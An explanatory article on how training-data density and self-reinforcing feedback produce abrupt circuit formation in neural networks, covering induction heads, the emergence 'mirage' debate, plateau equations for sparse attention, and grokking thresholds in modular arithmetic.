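# Data density thresholds and self-reinforcing circuit formation in neural network training

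## What circuits, abrupt learning and data density are

During training, a neural network develops internal mechanisms that no programmer wrote. Researchers call such a mechanism a circuit when they can identify its components and the computation those components perform together. Some circuits form abruptly, after a long period in which the network hardly improves. Some form only if the training data contain enough of a particular pattern. Data density is a general term for how much of the training data contains that pattern. A threshold is the value of a density measure at which a circuit goes from not forming to forming, for a specified model and length of training.

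A common explanation for the abruptness is self-reinforcing growth, in which each partly learned component increases the learning signal for the others. Progress is therefore slow while every component is weak and becomes fast soon afterwards. Published cases differ on whether the threshold can be predicted and whether it changes with model size.

### Training, components and circuits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model, for instance, takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures the model's error and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 at that position, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

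Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little (the gradient), and moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the gradient is the only learning signal, the weights barely move where the loss is nearly flat, even if very different weights would give a much lower loss.

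A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls before an abrupt drop. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses two variables to describe a small network. Training starts where the loss is nearly flat, and the plateau lasts until the variables reach a region where it falls steeply. Where a plateau ends depends partly on the chosen cut-off. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measures the time until performance reaches a set level, which for its simplest task is a fifth of the starting loss.

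Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the networks used in present-day language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a transformer as a stack of layers that all read from and add to one running record, with an entry for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. Feedforward blocks transform the contents of one position at a time, often supplying stored facts. Because each component only adds to the record, a researcher can remove one component's contribution, or replace it with the same component's output from another run, and see what changes. Researchers use these interventions to decide whether a set of components counts as a circuit. The usual test is whether the components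 and the connections between them are enough to reproduce the behaviour on a set of inputs that call for it. Passing this test does not rule out other routes through the network that do the same job.

The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how, given a text such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit raises the probability of "sat". It needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came immediately before. In the later layer, an induction head compares the current token, "cat", with those records, attends to the position where they match, and raises the score of the token there, "sat". Strictly, "induction head" refers only to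 the later head.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on familiar phrases. This behaviour is a simple form of in-context learning, which uses information in the input to solve a task without changing the weights. The alternative is memorisation, which stores the answers for particular training items in the weights.

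Neither head is much use alone, because the induction head can only find matches using the other head's records, and nothing else uses those records. The learning signal for each head therefore depends on how far the other has developed, so one would expect a plateau.

### Abrupt in time, in data and in size

Abruptness in training time is a sudden change within a single model's training run. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in a model with 1.9 billion weights. For the first trillion tokens, its scores on two multiple-choice examinations, C-Eval and MMLU, hovered around 27 and 26 per cent, hardly better than guessing among four answers. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, they rose to about 36 and 33 per cent. The training data mixture had not changed, and the developers could not explain the rise.

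An abrupt change in response to a data measure can be seen only by training many models and comparing them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts each model could reproduce. For models with 410 million weights, accuracy stayed near zero when the biographies made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the training tokens, and reached 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. The threshold for that model and length of training therefore lies between 30 and 40 per cent.

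Gu and colleagues also tested the effect of model size in separate runs, holding the share of biographies fixed and varying the model from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was close to zero up to a certain size, then climbed rapidly to above 60 per cent.

A jump along one of these axes does not imply a jump along another, and chance can make one kind of jump look like another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints. They used ten copies at each of five sizes, differing in their random starting weights, and looked for the step at which each copy could first continue a repeated sequence. The copies that learned to do this did so at scattered times, with larger ones learning earlier on average. Some of the small copies never learned,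 while all ten succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights. Size changed the odds of success, but someone with only one copy per size might well have reported a sharp threshold in model size.

### The mirage argument

A jump can also come from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this in response to reports that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose that the probability *p* of getting a single token right rises smoothly with model size, and that a test counts an answer as correct only if all *L* of its tokens are right. If the tokens are roughly independent, the score is *p* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, values of *p* of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give scores of 3, 17 and 59 per cent, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in the score. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar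 effect, because a model earns nothing on a question until it gives the correct option a higher probability than the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic by the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that two pass-or-fail metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

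The worry is serious and applies to many reported cases, but not all. One way to check is to use a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. On both measures, performance still began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. Gu and colleagues likewise found their jumps in both held-out loss and accuracy.

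*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who re-evaluated two leaderboard snapshots, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But a benchmark combines many skills. Barez and colleagues note that the overall loss can be smooth even when it is the sum of many jumps at different points. For the same reason, a gradual benchmark average is weak evidence about any one circuit.

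The other check is to look inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues chose tasks whose answer is a single token, so the exponent *L* has no effect. The probability of that token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, it recovered most of the missing performance under the same scoring. So for these tasks, at least, something in the network had changed quickly.

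Internal measurements do not always show a jump, though. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many heads develop gradually and only their combined effect is sharp. A claim of abruptness therefore needs to specify which quantity changes abruptly. The rise in the Index model is known only from accuracy, so it could still be partly an effect of scoring.

### Measures of data density

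Researchers measure data density in several ways that are not interchangeable. The simplest measure is the fraction of all possible examples used for training. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train networks to add two numbers modulo a prime *p*, a task with *p*² possible examples. When *p* = 251, there are 63,001 possible examples, so a fraction of 0.4 means training on about 25,200.

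Nobody can list all the possible examples of ordinary text, so its data density has to be measured as a frequency. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) count how often a pair of adjacent tokens recurs within the same stretch of text. Induction heads use this repetition.

Gu and colleagues use the mixing ratio *r*, the fraction of training tokens drawn from one dataset in a mixture. The ratio alone does not determine how often any one fact appears. In a run of 32 billion tokens with *r* = 0.1, the model goes through a set of 320,000 biographies about 100 times. In the same run, it would go through a set four times as large about 25 times.

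Task diversity is the number *K* of distinct items or tasks in the training set. It moves in the opposite direction from the other measures, because raising it lowers the density of every item when the total number of training examples is fixed. If a training run spreads one million questions evenly over *K* items, each item comes up 10,000 times when *K* is 100, 100 times when *K* is 10,000, and once when *K* is 1,000,000.

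In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a small transformer a list of labelled items, followed by a repeat of one of them without its label. The network could find the label in the list or recall it from training. When *K*, the number of distinct items in the training data, was well below about 10,000, the network memorised the labels; when *K* was well above that, it read them from the list. The circuit that reads the list therefore needs a minimum diversity of items, which limits how densely each item can recur. For the biographies, where memorisation is the desired outcome, the threshold is instead a minimum density.

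The ceiling is better thought of as a rate than a count, because training for twice as long doubles each item's appearances without changing *K*. In Nguyen and Reddy's set-up, with 128 questions per step, a given item is asked about roughly once every 8 steps when *K* is 1,000 and once every 78 steps when *K* is 10,000. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, report a similar floor for regression problems. Networks trained on too few distinct problems do poorly on new ones, but at 32,768 problems, just past the threshold, they match a standard statistical method.

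### What "predictable" can mean

The most demanding sense is a calculation from a run's settings before it starts. Aoyama and colleagues have a formula that uses only batch size and context length to calculate the point in training at which induction heads appear. Its coefficients are fitted to earlier runs, so those runs must be trained first. The formula also can't be used to predict whether the heads will form at all. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, though the formula still returns a number in those cases.

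Researchers can also predict the threshold from learning speeds they measure separately. Nguyen and Reddy measured that the time a feedforward network on its own takes to memorise *K* items grows roughly as *K* to the power 0.7. Their theory compares this with the time the in-context circuit needs, which grows in proportion to the length of the list. The threshold should therefore grow as the list length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43, and in trained transformers they measured an exponent of 1.41. The theory leaves a constant factor undetermined, so it predicts how the threshold changes with list length but not its exact value.

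Early detection means tracking an internal quantity during a training run to detect a circuit forming before the model's behaviour changes. This is a less demanding goal, but it would still be useful. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for it is retrospective, because researchers derive a measure from the finished circuit and then apply it to saved checkpoints.

A threshold is often a fit made after the experiments. Researchers train models across a range of data values, plot the results and read off where the curve turns. The figure of 10,000 items came from such a fit. A fit can become a prediction if it extends to untested cases. For example, Gu and colleagues fit the critical mixing ratio as a power law in model size, which gives a ratio for sizes that nobody has trained.

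### When "phase transition" is a tested claim

Much of this literature calls abrupt learning a phase transition, mostly by analogy. Aoyama and colleagues use the phrase interchangeably with "emergence", and Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift, without assuming it is discontinuous.

The term has a stricter meaning in physics. A large body of water freezes at a definite temperature, whereas a cluster of a few dozen molecules freezes over a range of temperatures that narrows as the cluster grows. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats emergence as requiring both an observable and a limit. The observable is a quantity that distinguishes the two states, which physicists call an order parameter. The limit describes whether the change keeps sharpening as the system grows or settles at some finite steepness. A steep curve measured at only one system size is not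 enough to tell which. Bi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on modular addition, and the results favoured a transition over a smooth crossover.

Gu and colleagues instead support the term with a proof. They show that for an ideal learner with limited capacity, the best way to divide that capacity between biographies and web text can change discontinuously as the mixing ratio rises. Applying this result to networks trained by gradient descent assumes that they come close to the ideal learner, which only experiments can check.

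## Learning to attend to one relevant token

The growth of a two-head induction circuit is hard to describe with equations, but a simpler problem has the same essential difficulty. A network receives many tokens, only one of which matters, and must learn both where that token is and what to do with it. Zucchet, D'Angelo, Lampinen and Chan study this problem in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Both heads of the induction circuit depend on sparse attention, which is attention concentrated on a few tokens.

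Attention in an untrained transformer is close to uniform. With 512 tokens in the context, the relevant one therefore makes up about 0.2 per cent of a head's output, and the gradient it produces is correspondingly weak.

### The task and its two variables

Each input is a sequence of *T* tokens, and each token is a vector of *d* random numbers. The correct answer is the last token multiplied by a fixed matrix. The other *T* − 1 tokens are irrelevant.

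The model is a simplified attention head with one adjustable score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head averages the tokens using those weights, then multiplies the average by an adjustable matrix. The scores in a real transformer depend on what the tokens contain, but here they depend only on position to keep the mathematics manageable.

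The scores and the matrix all start at zero. The irrelevant positions then keep equal scores throughout training, and the matrix grows only in the direction of the correct one, so two numbers describe the whole network:

- The weight *w* measures how much of the correct matrix the network has learned. It starts at 0 and should end at √d.
- The attention advantage Δa is the score of the relevant token minus the score of any other token. It also starts at 0.

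The attention on the relevant token, α, follows from the advantage:

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

When Δa is 0, α is 1/T. For α to reach one half with 512 tokens, Δa has to reach about 6.2.

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two variables change at these rates, where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) × [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

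The expression √d − αw, which appears in both equations, is the remaining error. The product αw is the amount of the correct answer that reaches the output, and it has to grow to √d. In the first equation, α multiplies this error because the matrix learns only from the share of the relevant token that gets through. The subtracted term is noise from the irrelevant tokens, which also pass through the matrix. The random error they add grows with *w*, so this term pulls *w* down.

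In the second equation, *w* multiplies the error. If *w* is zero, the output is zero wherever the head attends, so the gradient favours no position. The noise term is positive here because moving attention away from irrelevant tokens reduces the noise. The factor α(1 − α) comes from the softmax and is tiny when α is near 0 or 1.

### How the two variables speed each other up

At the start, the attention advantage Δa does not change, while *w* grows at a rate of 1/(√d T), which is 1/4,096 per unit of time for *T* = 512 and *d* = 64. The matrix therefore has to start learning first, from a signal that near-uniform attention has diluted 512-fold. Once *w* is above zero, Δa begins to rise, and each then speeds up the other's growth.

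For a long time this feedback has almost no visible effect. After 4,000 units of time in the same example, attention on the relevant token has only doubled, to about 0.4 per cent, and the loss has fallen by roughly 0.1 per cent. Within about another 1,500 units, the loss falls below a fifth of its starting value, with no change in the data or the training procedure.

After the drop, the roles reverse. The weight adjusts quickly and stays close to the best value for the current level of attention, while attention rises slowly towards 1 because its gradient through the softmax keeps shrinking.

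The reduction to two variables assumes idealised conditions, including infinitely small steps and a matrix that starts at exactly zero. Zucchet and colleagues compared it with ordinary training of the same model, using random starting matrices and batches of 32 examples. Over five runs, the two equations closely matched the measured loss, attention and weight.

### The length of the plateau

Near the start, α is approximately (1 + Δa)/T and the noise terms are negligible. Writing λ for 1/(√d T), the equations become:

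dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa)

dΔa/dt = λw

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1, where sinh and cosh are combinations of a growing and a shrinking exponential. At first *w* grows in proportion to time and Δa in proportion to time squared, so the weight grows faster. In the example, *w* is 0.1 after 410 units of time, when Δa is only 0.005. Later, both grow exponentially at the rate λ.

Substituting this solution into the loss shows that the loss has fallen by a fraction λ sinh(2λt) of its starting value. Setting that fraction equal to a chosen drop ε gives the plateau length:

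plateau ≈ ½ √d T × ln(2ε√d T)

The paper's main text leaves out the 2 inside the logarithm, which makes little difference. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the plateau length is proportional to the number of tokens, T, and to the square root of their dimension, d. In simulations of the toy model, Zucchet and colleagues fitted a plateau length of 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, with exponents almost exactly equal to the predicted 1 and 0.5.

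The formula predicts the actual length much less accurately. For *T* = 512, *d* = 64 and a loss reduction of 80 per cent, it gives about 18,000 units of time (16,600 without the 2), whereas the fitted law gives about 5,600. The linear approximation treats attention as growing in proportion to 1 + Δa, but the softmax makes it grow as e^Δa, which is much faster once Δa passes 1.

Keeping the exponential gives a better estimate. While α is small, the weight grows at a rate of about λe^Δa and the advantage at about λwe^Δa. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating gives Δa = w²/2. The time needed for runaway growth is 1/λ times the area under the curve e^(−w²/2) from w = 0 to infinity, which is about 1.25. The plateau therefore lasts about 1.25 √d T, or 5,100 units in the example. This estimate has no logarithm, which fits the clean power law in the simulations.

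### Two kinds of repetition

Slides for *The emergence of sparse attention* illustrate two kinds of repetition with the Harry Potter books. The name "Harry Potter" appears many times within one chapter, which is in-context repetition, and it appears more often than "Sirius Black" across all the books, which is cross-sample repetition.

With in-context repetition, the relevant token appears *B* times among the *T* positions, so uniform attention already gives it a share of B/T. Both variables then receive *B* times the initial signal, and the plateau shrinks to roughly 1/B of its length. In the example with 512 tokens, the fitted law gives a plateau of about 5,600 units for one appearance and 700 for eight. *B* is a measure of data density, and doubling it has the same effect as halving the context.

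To study cross-sample repetition, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with the same vector in a fraction *p* of the training examples. The matrix learns to handle that vector sooner than the others. This partial learning is enough to give attention a useful signal, so attention on the relevant position rises early. Because the position is the same in every example, the extra attention also speeds up learning for all the other vectors. The plateau is therefore shorter even on test data without the repeated vector.

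An analysis that adds a third variable, for the weight in the repeated direction, predicts that repetition divides the plateau length by √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With *d* = 64, this makes the plateau 17 per cent shorter when *p* is 0.1 and 44 per cent shorter when *p* is 0.2. As *p* approaches 1, the plateau length stops depending on the dimension, because the network needs to learn only one direction before attention can grow rapidly.

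The advantage is temporary because examples that contain the repeated vector carry no information about the other directions. The network takes longer to finish learning those directions, and a run without repetition eventually overtakes the run with it. The toy model still reaches a correct solution, but larger networks can also overfit to the repeated material.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trace a similar speed-up to a different cause. One of their tasks is to find which 6 of 20 input bits determine a label. A small network solved it in 1,500 steps when trained on 16,384 of the roughly one million possible inputs, but took more than 2,000 steps when trained on all of them. Each step processed the full training set, so using the smaller set reduced the computation about a hundredfold.

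Liu and colleagues argue that accidental patterns in a small sample make the network's second layer grow faster, which strengthens the gradient in the first layer, where the useful features form. Even an initial phase of training on random labels produced the speed-up. Choosing better starting scales or learning rates for each layer could remove the large dataset's disadvantage. Repetition may therefore help in practice partly because it corrects for poorly balanced layers. They do not expect to see the effect in many ordinary text collections, but think it may matter for structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

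### Tests on transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task. The relevant token could be anywhere in the sequence, and an extra input feature marked it. The loss still stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, and a power law still described the plateau's length without repetition and with in-context repetition, but the exponents were different. Doubling the context lengthened the plateau by about 74 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the toy model, and doubling the dimension lengthened it by nearly 150 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent. Cross-sample repetition still helped, though no power law fitted its effect well.

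Another experiment used associative recall, which is closer to what an induction head does. The network receives a list of key-value pairs such as "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A", followed by the key "Z", and must output "Y". Like the induction circuit, this requires two sparse attention patterns in different layers. A four-layer transformer learned both in a single abrupt transition.

The table gives the fitted exponents. For associative recall, the number of pairs stands in for context length and the vocabulary size for dimension.

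| Network and optimiser | Exponent for context length | Exponent for dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient descent | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| One-layer transformer, plain gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Four-layer transformer on associative recall, Adam | 2.25 | 0.79 |

Most of these runs use the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so weights with weak gradients still move at a reasonable speed. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam shortened the plateau by almost two orders of magnitude compared with plain gradient descent. It also nearly halved the exponent for context length. With plain gradient descent, that exponent is close to the toy model's value of 1, so the choice of optimiser explains much of the gap between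 the toy model and the transformer. It does not explain the exponent for dimension, which stays far above one half with either optimiser.

A derivation for another task suggests why Adam has this effect. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) studies a simple model that predicts one token from the previous one, with a vocabulary of *V* tokens. When each token has only a few likely successors, each weight receives a gradient from about one example in *V*. This shrinks the average gradient by a factor of *V*, but its random variation by only √*V*. Adam's steps depend on the ratio of the two, so the learning time grows as √*V*, compared with *V* under plain gradient descent. When each token has many likely successors, the learning time grows as *V* with Adam and *V*² with plain gradient descent. Adam halves the exponent in both cases,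 much as it does for context length in the attention task, even though this simple model has no attention and no feedback between components.

When the relevant token stayed in one position throughout training, the one-layer transformer's exponent for context length fell to about 0.3. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12 per cent, though Zucchet and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each size. Baherwani and colleagues, however, found that wider models with more heads learned better on their own synthetic tasks. They suggest that each head is a separate chance to learn the right pattern.

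The exponent of 2.25 in associative recall means that doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each of the two attention patterns adds its own dependence on length to the exponent, but they did not test this. In natural text, a longer context can instead help induction heads form, as Aoyama and colleagues found, since it has room for more repetitions.

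Repetition also sped up the learning of associative recall. In-context repetition made recall on test data without repetition appear up to four times sooner, and cross-sample repetition made it appear up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led to overfitting. For instance, if the queried key appears several times in the training contexts, the network can often answer by picking the most frequent value, a strategy that fails when every key appears once. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to recover late in training, perhaps because a few training examples still had no repetition.

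### When a plateau looks like a threshold

In the toy model, lower data density delays the circuit's formation but doesn't prevent it. The initial growth rate of *w* is B/(√d T), which is positive for every context length and number of repetitions.

A fixed training budget can make a difference in plateau length look like a threshold. With *T* = 4,096 and *d* = 64, the fitted law gives a plateau of about 44,000 units when the relevant token appears once and about 22,000 when it appears twice. Someone who trained every model for 30,000 units would find that one appearance fails and two succeed, and might report a threshold between them. With 50,000 units, both would succeed. In some of Zucchet and colleagues' hardest transformer runs, the transition came only after the 50,000 steps they had allowed.

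Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The networks learned the task with short rows, but with rows of 512 cells none made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias to the attention scores that favoured the correct three cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The networks could therefore perform the computation but lacked the attention pattern. A long plateau is a plausible explanation for the failure, although the experiment does not prove that the unaided networks would eventually have found the pattern.

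The toy model also leaves out two things that can turn a delay into a permanent failure. The first is a rival circuit that solves the task first and removes the learning signal, as memorisation can when a network classifies items. The second is a limit on training data, because the model has an unlimited supply of fresh examples. With a finite training set, the correct attention pattern may not be the most probable one. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) calculates which pattern is most probable for a training set of a given size, separately from whether an optimiser reaches it. For a copying task, the most probable pattern changes from uniform attention to attention on the relevant token as the amount of data grows.

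In the main task of *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026), the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the one before. At first all the attention heads focused on the most important group, and then individual heads switched to the others, one group at a time. With smaller training sets, the network went through fewer of these stages. With 600 samples, it attended to the first two groups but gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to fit the noise in its training data.

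## Modular arithmetic and the critical dataset size

Addition modulo a prime *p* gives the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*, so 60 + 70 gives 17 when *p* is 113. For this *p*, there are 113², or 12,769, ordered pairs of numbers to add. A researcher trains a small network on a fraction of these pairs and tests it on the rest.

The network can always fit a finite list of pairs by memorising the answers. A memorising circuit therefore competes with the circuit that does the addition, which does not happen in the toy model of sparse attention. The network memorises and does not generalise if it has fewer training pairs than a threshold called the critical dataset size. Researchers disagree about what determines this threshold, and their estimates for modular addition range from about 6 to 42 per cent of all pairs.

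### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. Each number was represented as an unrelated symbol, so the network could learn that 6 comes after 5 only from the equations. In one run, the network trained on half the equations for division modulo 97, and its accuracy on them was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations hardly improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. They named this late generalisation grokking.

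The delay between fitting the training data and generalising mostly disappeared with plenty of data and grew steeply with less. In one task, the network had to combine two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so five such cuts make it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training data did not grow. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95 per cent of the table.

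Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer computes once it has grokked addition modulo 113. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The attention and feedforward layers combine the two angles with the usual identities:

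cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is correct. With a single frequency *k*, some wrong answer would always score 99.8 per cent as much as the right one. The network used five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70 per cent.

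They then followed the circuit through training with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, and the excluded loss removes them. The run used 30 per cent of the pairs and strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights throughout training. It had three stages, counted in epochs (passes through the training set):

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The training loss fell, and the five frequencies contributed nothing.
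- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** The excluded loss rose, because the network relied increasingly on the circles even for pairs it had memorised. The test loss stayed flat.
- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the adding circuit had formed, when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it, so test accuracy is a poor measure of how fast the circuit grows. Even with their two measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

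### Circuit efficiency

Why does training replace a memorised solution that already fits the data? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit is cheaper. They measure cost by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The argument has five steps:

1. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Higher scores need larger weights.
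2. Weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces a given score with the smaller norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.
3. A memorising circuit has to store every additional pair, so the norm it needs for a given score grows with the dataset.
4. The general circuit already gives the right answer for an additional pair, so the norm it needs stays the same.
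5. With a handful of pairs, memorising is cheaper. As the dataset grows, the cost of memorising rises until it equals the cost of the general circuit. The dataset size at that crossing is the critical size.

This comparison is about where training ends up, unlike the thresholds that depend on which circuit forms first. The norm is also only one measure of complexity. Another is the local learning coefficient, which measures how many parameter directions the data constrain.

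Efficiency explains which circuit eventually dominates, but not why the general circuit takes over late. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay in a small simulation in which each circuit's strength is the product of two adjustable numbers. The two numbers speed up each other's growth, as in the attention model. One number in each pair started at zero. The other started at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the general one. The general circuit stayed negligible until about step 2,500 and then took over. With equal starting values there was no delay, and when they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. However, they chose the starting values that made the general circuit slow to develop, and they leave open why general circuits develop slowly in real networks.

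### Ungrokking, semi-grokking and weight decay

To test steps 3 and 4, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one of the circuits. They used random labels to force networks to memorise, and large datasets to produce networks that relied almost entirely on the circles. For a given score, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones, though the results varied a good deal between random starts.

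A more surprising prediction is that a network can lose the general circuit. Varma and colleagues trained networks to perfect accuracy on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset, which contained nothing that contradicted what they had learned. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The theory also implies that this strength shouldn't matter, because weight decay applies to both circuits alike and its strength cancels out of the comparison.

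Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Training might then produce either one or a mixture, and the theory does not determine which. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, an outcome they call semi-grokking. Other runs paused at middling accuracy, including one with 1,532 pairs that stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before reaching perfect test accuracy.

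Weight decay has a different effect when training time is limited. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps. Both results can be true, since stronger weight decay makes the general circuit form sooner without changing which circuit is ultimately more efficient. The starting weights also affect the delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) shows that networks trained on the same 70 per cent of pairs with the same regularisation switch from steady learning to grokking when their initial weights are multiplied by a larger factor.

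Grokking can occur without weight decay, which is a harder problem for the efficiency account. Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a bias toward small norms, though a weaker one than weight decay has.

The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that began with the general circuit still had about 70 per cent test accuracy after ungrokking on 800 to 1,000 pairs. A semi-grokking network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

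### The percolation account

Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, explains the threshold without comparing costs. Imagine every algorithm the network could implement as a point, with a line between two points if training can turn one into the other. More data add more lines. With too few lines, no route leads from memorisation to the general algorithm, however long training lasts. Physicists call the appearance of a connected route percolation. Gokhale argues that the rate of grokking is proportional to the amount of data above the critical size D_c:

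grokking time ∝ 1/(D − D_c)

Suppose D_c is 1,500 pairs and a network needs 10,000 steps to generalise with 2,500 pairs. It would need 20,000 steps with 2,000 pairs, 100,000 with 1,600 and a million with 1,510, and it would never generalise with 1,500.

Gokhale supports this law by citing *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), which derives a critical training fraction for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network represents each number by a vector and computes its answer only from the sum of the two vectors. If the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, the two vector sums must match because both answers are 14. Each match like this gives one equation. With enough equations, the vectors must lie at equal intervals along a line, and the network can then add pairs that were not in the training set. For random training sets, the chance of having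 enough equations rises abruptly when the set contains about 40 per cent of the 55 possible pairs.

In this theory, the grokking time is inversely proportional to a quantity that is usually zero below the threshold and grows with the amount of data above it. This resembles Gokhale's law, but Liu and colleagues describe the theory's agreement with trained networks as qualitative, so it doesn't establish the exact form of the relationship.

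Power's measurements allow a rough check of Gokhale's law. If each percentage point removed adds 45 per cent to the training time, going from 30 to 25 per cent of the data multiplies it by 6.4. For Gokhale's law to give the same total, the critical size D_c would have to be about 24 per cent. Removing the first point would then add 20 per cent to the time, and removing the fifth would more than double it. Power and colleagues report an exponential increase, which better fits a constant percentage increase per point and implies no critical size. Varma and colleagues describe the same curve as steeper than exponential, which would fit Gokhale's law. Long runs at several fractions just above the suspected threshold could settle the question.

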